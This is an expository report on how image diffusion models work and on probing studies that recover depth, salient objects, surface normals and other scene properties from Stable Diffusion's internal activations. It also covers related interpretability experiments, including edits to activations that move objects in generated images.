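# Scene structure and stagewise generation inside image diffusion models

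## How diffusion models make images and how their internals are examined

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from data. To make an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually over a dozen to a thousand steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this procedure could produce high-quality images, and text-to-image systems such as DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion made it widely known in 2022.

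Diffusion models learn from flat pictures, usually with captions. The training data doesn't usually record how far away anything is, which way a surface faces or which object is the main one. The generated images still look like photographs of three-dimensional places, with floors that recede and objects that block what is behind them. This raises the questions of whether a network trained only to denoise flat images builds an internal representation of the scene, and in what order the image forms. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) framed the first question as whether the network memorises superficial correlations between pixel values and words or learns something like a model of objects and how they are usually arranged.

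### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts by spoiling images. Take a clean image $x_0$, which is just an array of numbers, and an array $\varepsilon$ of the same size filled with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The noisy image at time $t$ is

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ scales the image down and $\sigma_t$ scales the noise up as $t$ grows. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is $\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$. This gradual corruption is the forward process, and it involves no learning. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 small steps, with the variance of the added noise rising from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. On that schedule the SNR falls from about 10,000 to about 0.00004, so almost nothing of the image survives. Many newer systems use a schedule from a closely related method, flow matching, in which $\alpha_t =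 1-t$ and $\sigma_t = t$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. Signal and noise then have equal weight exactly halfway. Stable Diffusion 3 works this way, as Sander Dieleman notes in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*.

One round of training goes like this. Pick an image, pick a time $t$ at random, draw some noise and mix the two. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and returns an estimate of the noise. Its loss is the squared error $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \rVert^2$, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower it. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because rearranging the mixing formula gives

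$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\alpha_t}$$

This $\hat{x}_0$ is the clean-image estimate. Some models predict $x_0$ directly, or a combination of image and noise, but at a given noise level simple arithmetic converts each prediction into the others.

### Why the best estimate is an average

Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. Suppose a noisy image is equally compatible with a dog facing left and a dog facing right, and let $D$ be the distance between those two pictures. A network that returns the left-facing dog has a squared error of 0 half the time and $D^2$ the other half, which averages to $D^2/2$. A network that returns the midpoint always has a squared error of $(D/2)^2 = D^2/4$. The midpoint therefore has the lower average error, even though it looks like a double exposure rather than a realistic picture of a dog. In general,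 the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of all compatible clean images, weighted by their probability: $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$. Dieleman (2023) notes in *Perspectives on diffusion* that this is unusual, because in most supervised learning the ideal network would reproduce its training targets exactly.

The same average also tells the sampler which way to move. Let $p_t$ be the probability density of noisy images at time $t$. The score is $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises its log-probability fastest. Computing it directly looks hopeless, since nobody can write down the density of natural images. Tweedie's formula gets around this. Write $m_t(x)$ for the average just described, the mean of all clean images compatible with the noisy image $x$. Then

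$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) = \frac{\alpha_t\, m_t(x) - x}{\sigma_t^2}$$

The score also equals the best estimate of the noise in $x$, negated and divided by $\sigma_t$, so a network that predicts noise gives the score directly.

*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) gives the proof in a few lines. The density $p_t$ is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on $\alpha_t x_0$ for each possible clean image $x_0$. The slope of a bump at $x$ is its height there times $(\alpha_t x_0 - x)/\sigma_t^2$. The score is the sum of these slopes divided by the total height. Each bump's share of the total height is the probability of its clean image given $x$, so the score points from the noisy image towards the (scaled) clean-image estimate. Learning to denoise therefore amounts to learning the shape of the image distribution.

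That identity is exact for a perfect denoiser but only approximate for a real network. Ho and Salimans (2022) note in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the output of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any density.

### One run from noise to picture

Generation, or the reverse process, begins with an array of pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise, the formula above turns this into a clean-image estimate, and the sampler builds a slightly less noisy image from it. The sampler of Ho and colleagues mixes in a little fresh random noise each time and takes all 1,000 steps. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, dropped the fresh noise. Their sampler, DDIM, moves from time $t$ to the next lower noise level $s$ by

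$$x_s = \alpha_s\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_s\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The method takes the current estimate of the picture and adds back the estimated noise at reduced strength. It works with networks already trained the older way and produced good images 10 to 50 times faster.

At the first step the input carries almost no information, so the average runs over nearly everything the model could draw for that prompt, and the clean-image estimate is a featureless blur. As the noise falls, fewer clean images are compatible with the input, and the average sharpens. Ho and colleagues saw large-scale features appear first and details last. They also took noisy images of faces from various points in the process and finished each one several times with different random noise. Versions finished from the same very noisy image shared only large-scale features, while those finished from a nearly clean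 one differed only in fine detail.

The clean-image estimate usually becomes recognisable well before the noisy image $x_t$ does, so a claim that some property is readable "before the picture is recognisable" depends on which of the two the researcher looked at.

In this report, "early steps" are the first steps of generation, when noise is high, and "late steps" are the last, when noise is low. Papers number the steps differently. Ho and colleagues count down from 1,000 to 1 as the image forms, while Chen and colleagues count up from 1 to 15. Flow-matching papers often put noise at $t=0$ and data at $t=1$, a reversal that Dieleman warns about, so $t=0.1$ can mean a nearly clean image in one paper and nearly pure noise in another.

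When sampling adds no fresh noise, the starting noise completely determines the finished image, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) sets out. Song and colleagues found that the same starting noise gives pictures with similar high-level features even when the number of steps changes. The update can also be run in reverse, a procedure called DDIM inversion. It starts from a real photograph and raises the noise level one step at a time, producing a noise array from which the model will regenerate something close to the photograph. The inversion is approximate because each backward step needs the network's output at a noisier image that has not yet been computed, so the output at the current image is used instead. DDIM inversion lets researchers study a real photograph as though the model had generated it.

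### Latent diffusion, the U-Net and the transformer

The most powerful diffusion models of 2021 that worked directly on pixels took between 150 and 1,000 GPU-days to train. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, argued that much of that computation went into detail viewers can't see. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image to a small code and expand it again, and then ran diffusion on the code. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion v1 shrinks each side eightfold and produces four channels, so a 512×512 colour image becomes a 64×64×4 array with 48 times fewer numbers. The formulas above still apply, with $x_0$ standing for the code. The code is still a spatial grid whose cells line up roughly with patches of the picture, so researchers can overlay a map of internal activations on a depth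 map.

The denoiser in these early systems was a U-Net. Its encoder shrinks the image in stages, the bottleneck processes it at the lowest resolution, and its decoder expands it back. This encoder and decoder are parts of the denoiser, separate from the autoencoder's. Skip connections pass each encoder stage's output directly to the decoder stage of matching size, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. Most layers are convolutions, which combine only neighbouring positions.

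Self-attention lets distant positions exchange information. Every position produces a query, a key and a value, all vectors. The layer compares each query with every key, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Rombach and colleagues brought in the prompt through cross-attention, which uses the same formula with queries from image positions and keys and values from the encoded text. For each word in the prompt, the weights then form a map of how strongly each part of the image draws on that word.

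*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, or DiT. The DiT cuts the code into small patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of near-identical attention blocks. A 256×256 image has a 32×32×4 code, which becomes 256 tokens when the patches are 2×2. The largest model had 28 blocks and 1,152 numbers per token. It beat the earlier diffusion models on the standard ImageNet benchmark, and Peebles and Xie concluded that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images were not crucial.

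Most leading text-to-image systems are now diffusion transformers trained with flow matching, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Some keep cross-attention. Others join text and image tokens into one sequence, with either shared weights (single-stream) or separate weights for each kind of token (dual-stream). In the second group, the word-to-image attention weights are one block of a larger attention matrix. Chen and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion v1, a U-Net, and a result about its decoder has no exact counterpart in a diffusion transformer whose blocks all work at one resolution.

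Nearly all of these systems also use classifier-free guidance. During training, Ho and Salimans randomly blanked out the conditioning information $c$ (a class label in their experiments, the prompt in a text-to-image model), so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. At generation time they combined the two outputs:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

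Setting $w=0$ gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger $w$ pushes it further in whatever direction the prompt moves it. As $w$ increases, individual images improve but variety drops. With guidance, the network produces two sets of activations at every step, one with the prompt and one without. Guidance also deliberately pushes the clean-image estimate past the average of compatible images.

### Probes, controls and interventions

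An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces at one image position during one denoising step. Researchers record activations from the U-Net's bottleneck, decoder stages or attention layers, or from a transformer's successive blocks. Chen and colleagues recorded the outputs of all 16 self-attention layers at each of 15 steps.

A linear probe is a linear map trained to predict some property, such as depth, from these vectors while the diffusion model's weights stay frozen. Because the probe can only weight and add the numbers in the vectors, it has little capacity to compute depth itself. Accurate predictions therefore suggest that the vectors already contained depth information in a simple form.

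Activations have hundreds of dimensions or more, so a probe can fit accidental patterns in them. The usual control is to train the same probe on the same architecture with random, untrained weights. The probe can still reach some accuracy there, because an untrained network passes along some information about its input and the labels have regularities of their own (main objects tend to sit near the centre). That accuracy doesn't come from anything the model learned, so the evidence of learning is how much higher the probe scores on the trained model.

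Even a large gap is only a correlation, since a network can carry information that its output never depends on. Changing the activations tests whether the output depends on that information. Chen and colleagues chose a new target, such as the main object shifted sideways, and adjusted the activations until the prediction of the unchanged probe matched it. They then continued generation from the altered activations, with the same prompt and starting noise, and measured whether the object in the finished picture had moved. If it moves as predicted, the activations that the probe uses help to cause the layout. A failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may have detected a by-product that doesn't affect the picture, or the edit may have pushed the activations into a state that never occurs in normal generation.

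## Depth and salient objects in the activations of Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues ran probes and then interventions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained without depth data. They avoided Stable Diffusion 2 because it introduced depth as an input.

Chen and colleagues looked for relative depth, meaning how near each pixel is compared with the rest of the same picture. They also looked for a cruder split between the salient object, the region that stands out to a viewer as the main subject, and everything else. They treat this split as a two-valued kind of depth, partly because Stable Diffusion often produces a sharp subject against a blurred background. This is a loose use of "depth", since a painting on a wall can be the salient object without being any nearer than the wall.

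### Labels for scenes that never existed

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each, using a different prompt and starting noise for every image. The prompts came from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of captioned images that Stable Diffusion's developers had also used to fine-tune the model. Generated images don't show a real scene whose depth can be measured, so the researchers took their labels from two other networks, which they ran on the finished images.

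For the salient object, they used a network from *TRACER* (Lee, Shin and Han, 2021), trained on photographs to mark the main subject pixel by pixel. For depth, they used MiDaS, from *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues, 2019). MiDaS estimates inverse depth up to an unknown scale and shift, with higher values for nearer things. Ranftl and colleagues accepted the unknown scale and shift because much of their training data, including 3D films, came from stereo cameras whose exact geometry nobody had recorded. An error against a MiDaS map is therefore not in metres, and is meaningful only in comparison with other errors on the same scale.

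Chen and colleagues excluded 38% of the 1,000 images the model generated. They removed sexual and violent content, visibly corrupted images (about 10% of the set), images without depth, such as black-and-white comic art, and any image in which TRACER found no salient object. Of the remaining 617 images, they used 246 to train the probes and 371 to test them. The training set is larger than the number of images suggests, because every position in every image supplies an example. Because of the exclusions, the results describe only coherent images with an identifiable subject.

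### What the probes recovered

The activation at each position is a vector of $c$ numbers, one per channel. The depth probe multiplies this vector by a $c \times 1$ matrix to get one depth value. The salient-object probe uses a $c \times 2$ matrix to get one score for "object" and one for "background", and the position gets the label with the higher score. Each probe uses its own matrix at every position. At the layers with 1,280 channels, the depth probe has 1,280 weights and the salient-object probe has 2,560.

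The self-attention layers work on grids from 64×64 down to 8×8, while the labels are 512×512 pixels, so Chen and colleagues enlarged the probe's output by interpolation before comparing it with the labels. They trained a separate probe for every layer and step, for a total of 240 probes per property.

They scored depth by root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better, and the salient object by the Dice coefficient. For two sets of pixels $A$ and $B$, Dice is

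$$\frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Suppose the label marks 4 pixels as the object and the probe marks 6, including those 4. Dice is then $2 \times 4 / (4+6) = 0.8$. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. Lee Dice proposed the measure in 1945 to gauge how closely two species are associated, and Thorvald Sørensen independently arrived at nearly the same formula, according to Carass, Roy and colleagues in *Evaluating White Matter Lesion Segmentations with Refined Sørensen-Dice Analysis* (2020). They warn that a single Dice score for a whole image can hide missed small objects when the number of objects varies. This matters less when each picture has one main subject.

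| Source of the activations | Salient object (Dice) | Depth (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Diffusion model, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained diffusion model, step 15, best result | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The figures for the trained diffusion model at step 15 are averages over the self-attention layers in the U-Net's decoder. Nearly all of the improvement came within the first five steps. After that, the salient-object score barely changed, while the depth results improved slightly.

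The autoencoder rows show whether the compressed code already contains depth in a simple form that the diffusion model merely passes along. Chen and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the self-attention layer in the autoencoder. Step 15 is a fairer comparison than step 5, where the gap is large (0.84 against 0.15) but the code is still full of noise and the autoencoder is meant to handle clean codes. At step 15, the autoencoder does reasonably well on the salient object but badly on depth, with an error of 0.84 against the diffusion model's 0.47. So the diffusion network seems to add a good deal to what the autoencoder makes linearly readable, especially for depth.

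The untrained network is a weaker baseline than it looks, at least for the salient object. If the object fills a quarter of the picture, a probe that labels every pixel "object" gets a Dice score of $2 \times 0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.4$, which is higher than the untrained network's 0.30. The probes on the untrained network probably labelled almost everything background, which would give a low score because Dice gives no credit for correctly labelled background.

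A tougher baseline would be a fixed map of where main objects usually sit. The probe isn't given positions directly, but the activations contain them. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, passed 500 photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a little noise added and trained a linear probe to predict the grid coordinates of each activation. This linear probe was right more than 90% of the time in the lower-resolution blocks. The network learns this position information during training, so a randomly initialised network is a poor control for it.

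Position in the image alone can't explain the salient-object result. A probe that used only position would predict the same map for every image, but the actual predictions picked out people's limbs in one image and chair legs in another. Position could explain more of the depth result, because the bottom of a photograph usually shows nearer things than the top. Using an average depth map as the prediction for every image, and measuring its error, would show how much of the drop in error from 0.95 to 0.47 comes from information about the individual image.

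Depth was easiest to read in the middle of the decoder. At step 15, the best of the decoder's three 16×16 layers had an error of 0.474, compared with 0.519 for the better of the encoder's two 16×16 layers and 0.594 at the bottleneck. Convolutional layers did worse than self-attention layers and improved only on the 8×8 grid, where a 3×3 filter covers much of the image. Chen and colleagues suggest that working out depth requires context from the whole image, which self-attention provides. This is plausible but incomplete, since a convolutional layer that follows an attention layer receives its output and could pass on the same information.

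### Readable before the picture is?

A probe on the activations already outlines the salient object at step 2, and a depth probe gives the layout of a hotel room by step 5. The images that Chen and colleagues decoded at those steps look like noise. TRACER, a salient-object detector, could not find the object in them, and MiDaS, a depth estimator, could not estimate the room's depth until step 11. The activations therefore appear to represent the scene before it is visible in the decoded image.

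The comparison between the probes and the TRACER and MiDaS models is weaker than it looks. TRACER and MiDaS learned from photographs and film frames. Lee and colleagues list flips, contrast changes and blur among the alterations to TRACER's training images, but no added noise. The two models' failure on heavy noise mainly shows that the images were unlike those they were trained on. The diffusion model was trained entirely on noisy codes, and each probe was fitted to activations from the same step at which it was tested.

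Another problem is that they decoded the noisy code $x_t$ rather than the clean-image estimate. Even at step 2, that estimate may well contain a blurry blob where the object will be. A fair test would decode the estimate and run TRACER on it, or retrain TRACER on noisy images.

None of this changes the finding that a linear map at step 5 recovers the main object's final position with a Dice score of 0.84. But no one has shown that the activations at that step contain anything a viewer couldn't see in the model's own current estimate.

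Layout also appears early in newer models. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found coarse layout and large object boundaries in the features of Stable Diffusion 2 by 20 to 30% of the way through generation, and a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer. The paper plotted the main directions in which the features vary and did not use depth labels, so its evidence is more about layout than depth.

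### Moving the object by editing activations

To find out whether Stable Diffusion uses what the probes read, Chen and colleagues tried to move the main object. One intervention went as follows:

1. Take a finished test image and its salient-object mask. Shift the mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and by 90 to 120 pixels vertically, in randomly chosen directions.
2. Start generation again with the same weights, prompt and starting noise.
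3. At a self-attention layer in the decoder, stop before the activations pass to the next layer. Apply the frozen probe and compute its loss against the shifted mask.
4. Calculate the gradient of that loss with respect to the activations, and adjust the activations to lower it. Repeat until the probe's output matches the shifted mask.
5. Put the altered activations in place of the originals and carry on. Do the same at the other decoder self-attention layers throughout the first five steps, then let generation finish undisturbed.
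6. Run TRACER on the new image and compare its mask with the shifted one.

In symbols, with $p$ for the probe, $d'$ for the shifted mask and $\mathcal{L}$ for the probe's training loss, the gradient in the fourth step is

$$g = \frac{\partial\, \mathcal{L}(p(a),\, d')}{\partial a}$$

There were 1,855 interventions, five shifts for each of the 371 test images. The median Dice coefficient between the shifted mask and the object in the new image was 0.69. The null baseline, which compares the shifted mask with the object in the original image, was 0.46.

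That null is high for an object that hasn't moved because the shift is small enough for the target position to overlap the original one. A square object 300 pixels wide, moved 100 pixels across and 100 down, overlaps its old position in a 200×200 square, which gives a Dice of 0.44. The rise to 0.69 is a substantial move towards the target, though an imperfect one in most cases.

The depth intervention worked the same way, except that Chen and colleagues shifted the whole MiDaS map, filled the empty strips with the values at its edge, and edited all 16 self-attention layers during the first three steps. The edited images had a median error of 0.63 against the shifted map, compared with 1.02 for the original images. In preliminary runs, editing more than five steps for the object, or more than three for depth, brought no further gain, and edits made late in generation couldn't effectively move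 the object.

Shifting a whole depth map also shifts the outline of anything in the foreground, so the depth result could largely repeat the salient-object result. Chen and colleagues separated the two better in a smaller experiment. They copied an object's depth values to another place in the map, and a second object appeared at that place in the picture. When they then made the copy more distant in the target map and shrank it to match the perspective, the new object receded, becoming blurred in some pictures and smaller in one. This looks like control over depth in particular, but each target map needed manual work, so there are only a handful of examples and no overall score.

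### Did the edits change only what they were meant to?

Chen and colleagues' intervention moves activations partly off the axis that the probe had found, although they describe it as a shift along that axis. For a linear probe with two outputs, the gradient at each position points along a single axis, the difference between the "object" weights and the "background" weights. But they applied the gradient with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate by the recent size of its own gradient, so channels with tiny probe weights move about as far as channels with large ones. The edit therefore also changes channels that hardly affect the probe and may affect the picture in other ways.

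*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured side effects of this sort in the language model BERT. The researchers edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They then used separately trained probes to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how fully that property changed (completeness) and how far the grammatical number of another noun in the sentence stayed the same (selectivity). In the final layer, gradient-based edits scored 0.73 to 0.89 for completeness but only 0.37 to 0.40 for selectivity. An edit built from linear classifiers scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. The gradient-based edits used nonlinear probes and were the most reliable method in BERT's earlier layers, so these figures don't carry over to Stable Diffusion. They do show that an edit can make the intended change and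 also alter much else, and the scores for the Stable Diffusion interventions measure only the intended change.

Even so, collateral damage is a poor explanation for the main result. Damage might ruin an image or alter its style, but it would not tend to put the object in the position set by a randomly shifted mask. The interventions are good evidence that these activations help determine where the main object ends up, but weaker evidence that the network represents "salience" as such. The same edits might work by marking where the picture should be in sharp focus, or where the thing named in the prompt belongs, since both regions coincide with the main object in most pictures.

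### A nonlinear depth readout from the same period

In *DAG*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022) had independently read depth out of a diffusion model half a year earlier. They started from almost the opposite view, that diffusion models often produced geometrically implausible rooms and buildings, and wanted to use the model's own features to correct this.

Their models generated bedrooms and churches. For each pixel, they joined the features from five decoder layers and fed them, with the timestep, to a small multilayer perceptron, a nonlinear network. The labels again came from another depth estimator. With 100 labelled images, the predictor came close to the accuracy it reached with 1,000. Its predictions were useless at timesteps of 800 and above, out of 1,000, so they trained it only on timesteps below 800. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that depth becomes readable fairly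 early but not at once. The two onsets can't be compared more closely because the same timestep can mean different amounts of noise in different models.

Kim and colleagues then used the readout to steer generation. At each step they compared the depth prediction from five layers with a poorer one from a single layer, and adjusted the noisy image to bring the poorer prediction closer to the better one. They also used a small diffusion model trained on depth maps to adjust the image toward realistic-looking depth. Together, these adjustments lowered a measure of the distance between the depth maps of generated and real bedrooms from 15.71 to 13.93. For churches it fell only slightly, from 17.69 to 17.31.

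This improved the pictures somewhat, but it doesn't test whether the model relies on its depth information. The nudges altered the noisy image instead of the activations, and the result had no chosen depth map to match. Because the readout was nonlinear, it's also unclear how much of the depth calculation happens in the perceptron. The linear probes and targeted edits of Chen and colleagues are stronger evidence on both points. Later work cites them for the finding that latent diffusion features encode depth linearly, including *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), which looks for viewing direction in frozen models. Chen and colleagues also suggest that depth takes a simpler form in Stable Diffusion than in the model Kim and colleagues studied, but the success of a nonlinear readout isn't evidence that a linear one would have failed.

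## Surface normals, lighting, materials and other readable scene properties

Besides depth and the main subject, a photograph depends on which way each surface faces, how much light reaches it, what it is made of, and which objects support or hide others. Most of these properties can be read from the activations of diffusion models, though materials and partly hidden objects are harder than the rest.

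### What there is to read

A salient-object mask is less demanding than the other properties because it needs only a yes-or-no label at each position, and a change in colour or sharpness often shows where the outline is.

The surface normal is the direction perpendicular to the visible surface, written as three numbers. If $z(x,y)$ is depth as seen by a distant camera, the normal points along

$$\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x},\ \frac{\partial z}{\partial y},\ -1\right)$$

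so it depends on how depth changes between neighbouring pixels. A false bump that rises 1 cm over 2 cm barely affects the depth error for a whole room, but it tilts the normal by about 27°.

Albedo is the fraction of light that a surface reflects, and shading is the light that reaches it. In the simplest model, a pixel's brightness is albedo times shading. A brightness of 0.2 could come from a dark wall in strong light (0.25 × 0.8) or a pale wall in shadow (0.8 × 0.25), and only the surroundings can show which it is. In 1978, Barrow and Tenenbaum introduced the name "intrinsic images" for maps of depth, orientation, reflectance and illumination.

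Material is hard to probe for because two pieces of the same fabric can differ in colour and shape. A probe that labels each position separately can't express relations between regions, such as support (what rests on what), the link between an object and its shadow, and occlusion (one object partly hiding another).

### Questions about pairs of regions

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) turned each property into a yes-or-no question about two regions, A and B, of a real photograph. For occlusion, they asked whether A and B are parts of one object split by something in front of it. Their labels came from existing annotated datasets, whereas Chen and colleagues had to rely on another network's estimates for their depth probes.

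The researchers added noise to a photograph, passed it through Stable Diffusion once with an empty prompt, and averaged the activations inside each of two regions to get vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$. They gave a linear classifier $v_A - v_B$ for support and depth, where the order of the regions matters, and $|v_A - v_B|$ for the other questions. They used 400 training images per question, tried all eight U-Net stages and timesteps at intervals of 20, chose the best combination on 100 other images, and scored it on separate test images.

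The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random true pair above a random false one. Random guessing scores 50%. The table compares Stable Diffusion with DINOv2, trained on images without labels or captions; OpenCLIP, trained to match images with captions; and VQGAN, an older image generator.

| Question | Stable Diffusion | Its best timestep (of 1,000) | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
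|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 96.3 | 360 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Perpendicular planes | 86.0 | 160 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Same material | 83.6 | 20 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| Support | 92.1 | 120 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Object and its shadow | 95.4 | 160 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Same object, split by occlusion | 84.8 | 180 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Which is farther | 99.6 | 60 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |

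Stable Diffusion scores lowest on material and occlusion, and only slightly higher on perpendicular planes. It scores nearly the same as DINOv2 except on the two questions about planes, where it scores higher. Zhan and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences probably mean little.

Some of the high scores partly reflect easy questions. VQGAN scores 89.0 on shadows, so a score of 95.4 is less impressive than it looks. The depth question is also easy, because Zhan and colleagues kept only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. The models differ most on perpendicular planes, where Stable Diffusion and VQGAN are 24 points apart. The comparison included no untrained network, and the models differ in size and training data, so the gaps can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

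For every question, the best activations came from the second of the four decoder stages after the bottleneck, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that depth is easiest to read in the middle of the decoder. The best timesteps all had fairly low noise, which corresponds to late steps of generation. The scores therefore measure what the network extracts from a photograph that is already largely visible. They don't show when the same properties become readable as a new image forms.

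Zhan and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion to fill in masked parts of photographs. It usually drew plausible shadows and supports, but in one case it gave a partly hidden cat a second tail instead of connecting the visible one to its body, and in another it blurred the boundary between two materials. These failures match the low probe scores, but they are hand-picked examples. A low score could also mean the information is present in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

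### Getting whole maps out of the generator

The plane questions test surface orientation only crudely, and none of the seven tests albedo or shading. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, recovered full maps of normals, depth, albedo and shading by slightly modifying Stable Diffusion itself. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices. For an input activation $a$, the layer's output becomes

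$$o = Wa + W_u W_l\, a$$

where training changes only $W_u$ and $W_l$. If $W$ is 1,280 × 1,280, it has about 1.64 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 8 × 1,280 = 20,480. Du and colleagues put adapters on the self-attention and cross-attention layers. The modified network takes a photograph and a prompt such as "surface normal", and returns the map in a single pass through the same decoder that normally produces pictures. At rank 8 the adapters add 1.59 million parameters, or 0.17% of the model. At rank 2 they add 0.4 million and still give reasonable normals.

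The training targets came from two specialised networks, Omnidata-v2 for normals and ZoeDepth for depth. On real photographs with measured geometry, the adapted model's normals had a higher mean error than Omnidata-v2's (20.3° against 18.9°) but a lower median error (12.5° against 13.4°). Its depth error was lower than ZoeDepth's (0.205 against 0.269), although ZoeDepth got more pixels within 25% of the true depth. For albedo and shading, Du and colleagues could only measure agreement with another method's estimates on generated images, so those results are much less certain.

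A randomly initialised U-Net with the same adapters failed to produce normals, so the adapters depend on something Stable Diffusion learned. But before the adapters were trained, the model may have had only features useful for computing normals, such as edges, textures and object parts, and the adapters may have learned the last part of the calculation. A linear probe for normals on a 1,280-channel layer has much less capacity to learn part of the calculation, since it has 3,840 weights, about 400 times fewer than the rank-8 adapters. Adapters also change the attention layers, and so change what every later layer receives.

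The results with more labels strengthen this worry. With 250 labelled images, the adapted model's mean error was 27.7° and a linear probe's was 29.1°. With 4,000, the adapted model's error fell to 20.3°, while the probe's fell only to 28.5°. Du and colleagues conclude that information about normals is spread across the network, so a probe on one layer misses it. That may be right, but the adapters could equally have used the extra labels to learn a better calculation, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how the models use this information during generation.

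An earlier result from a different kind of generator is stronger evidence that image generators encode these properties. StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, turns a vector $w$ into an image $G(w)$ in one pass, without denoising. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) left its weights unchanged and searched, for each property, for a single offset $d$ that makes $G(w+d)$ the property map of $G(w)$ for every $w$. They typically used about 2,000 generated images for the search, though 200 were often enough.

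The offsets worked for normals, depth, albedo, shading and segmentation. Measured against ZoeDepth's maps, StyleGAN's depth had an error of 0.102, compared with 0.124 to 0.139 for other specialised networks. Its normals were clearly worse than those of the specialised networks. As a control, Bhattad and colleagues looked for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of the picture, and found none. But swapping halves is very different from recolouring each surface, so a recolouring with no physical meaning would have been a better control. Even so, a single fixed offset has little capacity to learn a calculation, and its success shows that diffusion models aren't the only image generators with readable intrinsic maps.

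### One view is easier than two

One might expect a model that represents an object's three-dimensional shape to recognise the same point on it from another side. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested this, along with depth and surface normals, in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*. Their depth and normal probes were nonlinear and combined several layers, because they saw no reason why a network should store geometry linearly or in one place.

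On single images of rooms and objects, DINOv2 did best and Stable Diffusion 2.1 came a close second, with detail as fine as chair legs. CLIP did poorly, often producing little more than rough regularities such as floors facing up. OpenCLIP scored 99.2 on Zhan and colleagues' depth question, but they used a larger model, and ranking two well-separated regions is far easier than drawing a detailed map.

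El Banani and colleagues compared pairs of views without training a probe. They matched each position in one image to the position in the other with the most similar features, and checked whether the two showed the same physical point. Stable Diffusion was among the best models when the viewpoint hardly changed and among the worst when it changed a lot. Its mistakes on chairs tended to match one leg to a different one, apparently based on the type of part and its place in the picture. El Banani and colleagues describe such representations as consistent within a view but not in 3D.

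I would not read this as undermining the single-view results.

The normal of a table top, measured relative to the camera, changes when the camera moves, so even features that encode camera-relative geometry perfectly could fail a test that requires them to be similar from every side. The failure is still evidence against a stable, viewpoint-independent model of the object.

Video models do better across views. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to predict depth, camera position and the location of every visible point in one shared 3D space from the frozen features of four frames. On large, cluttered scenes, the point error was 1.05 with features from the video generator Wan 2.1-14B, 1.38 with features from Fast3R, a network trained for 3D reconstruction, and 2.81 with DINOv2 features. Wan processes the frames together,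 so its features can already combine views, while DINOv2 processes each frame separately. The result therefore doesn't carry over to image models.

### Intrinsic maps early in a video model

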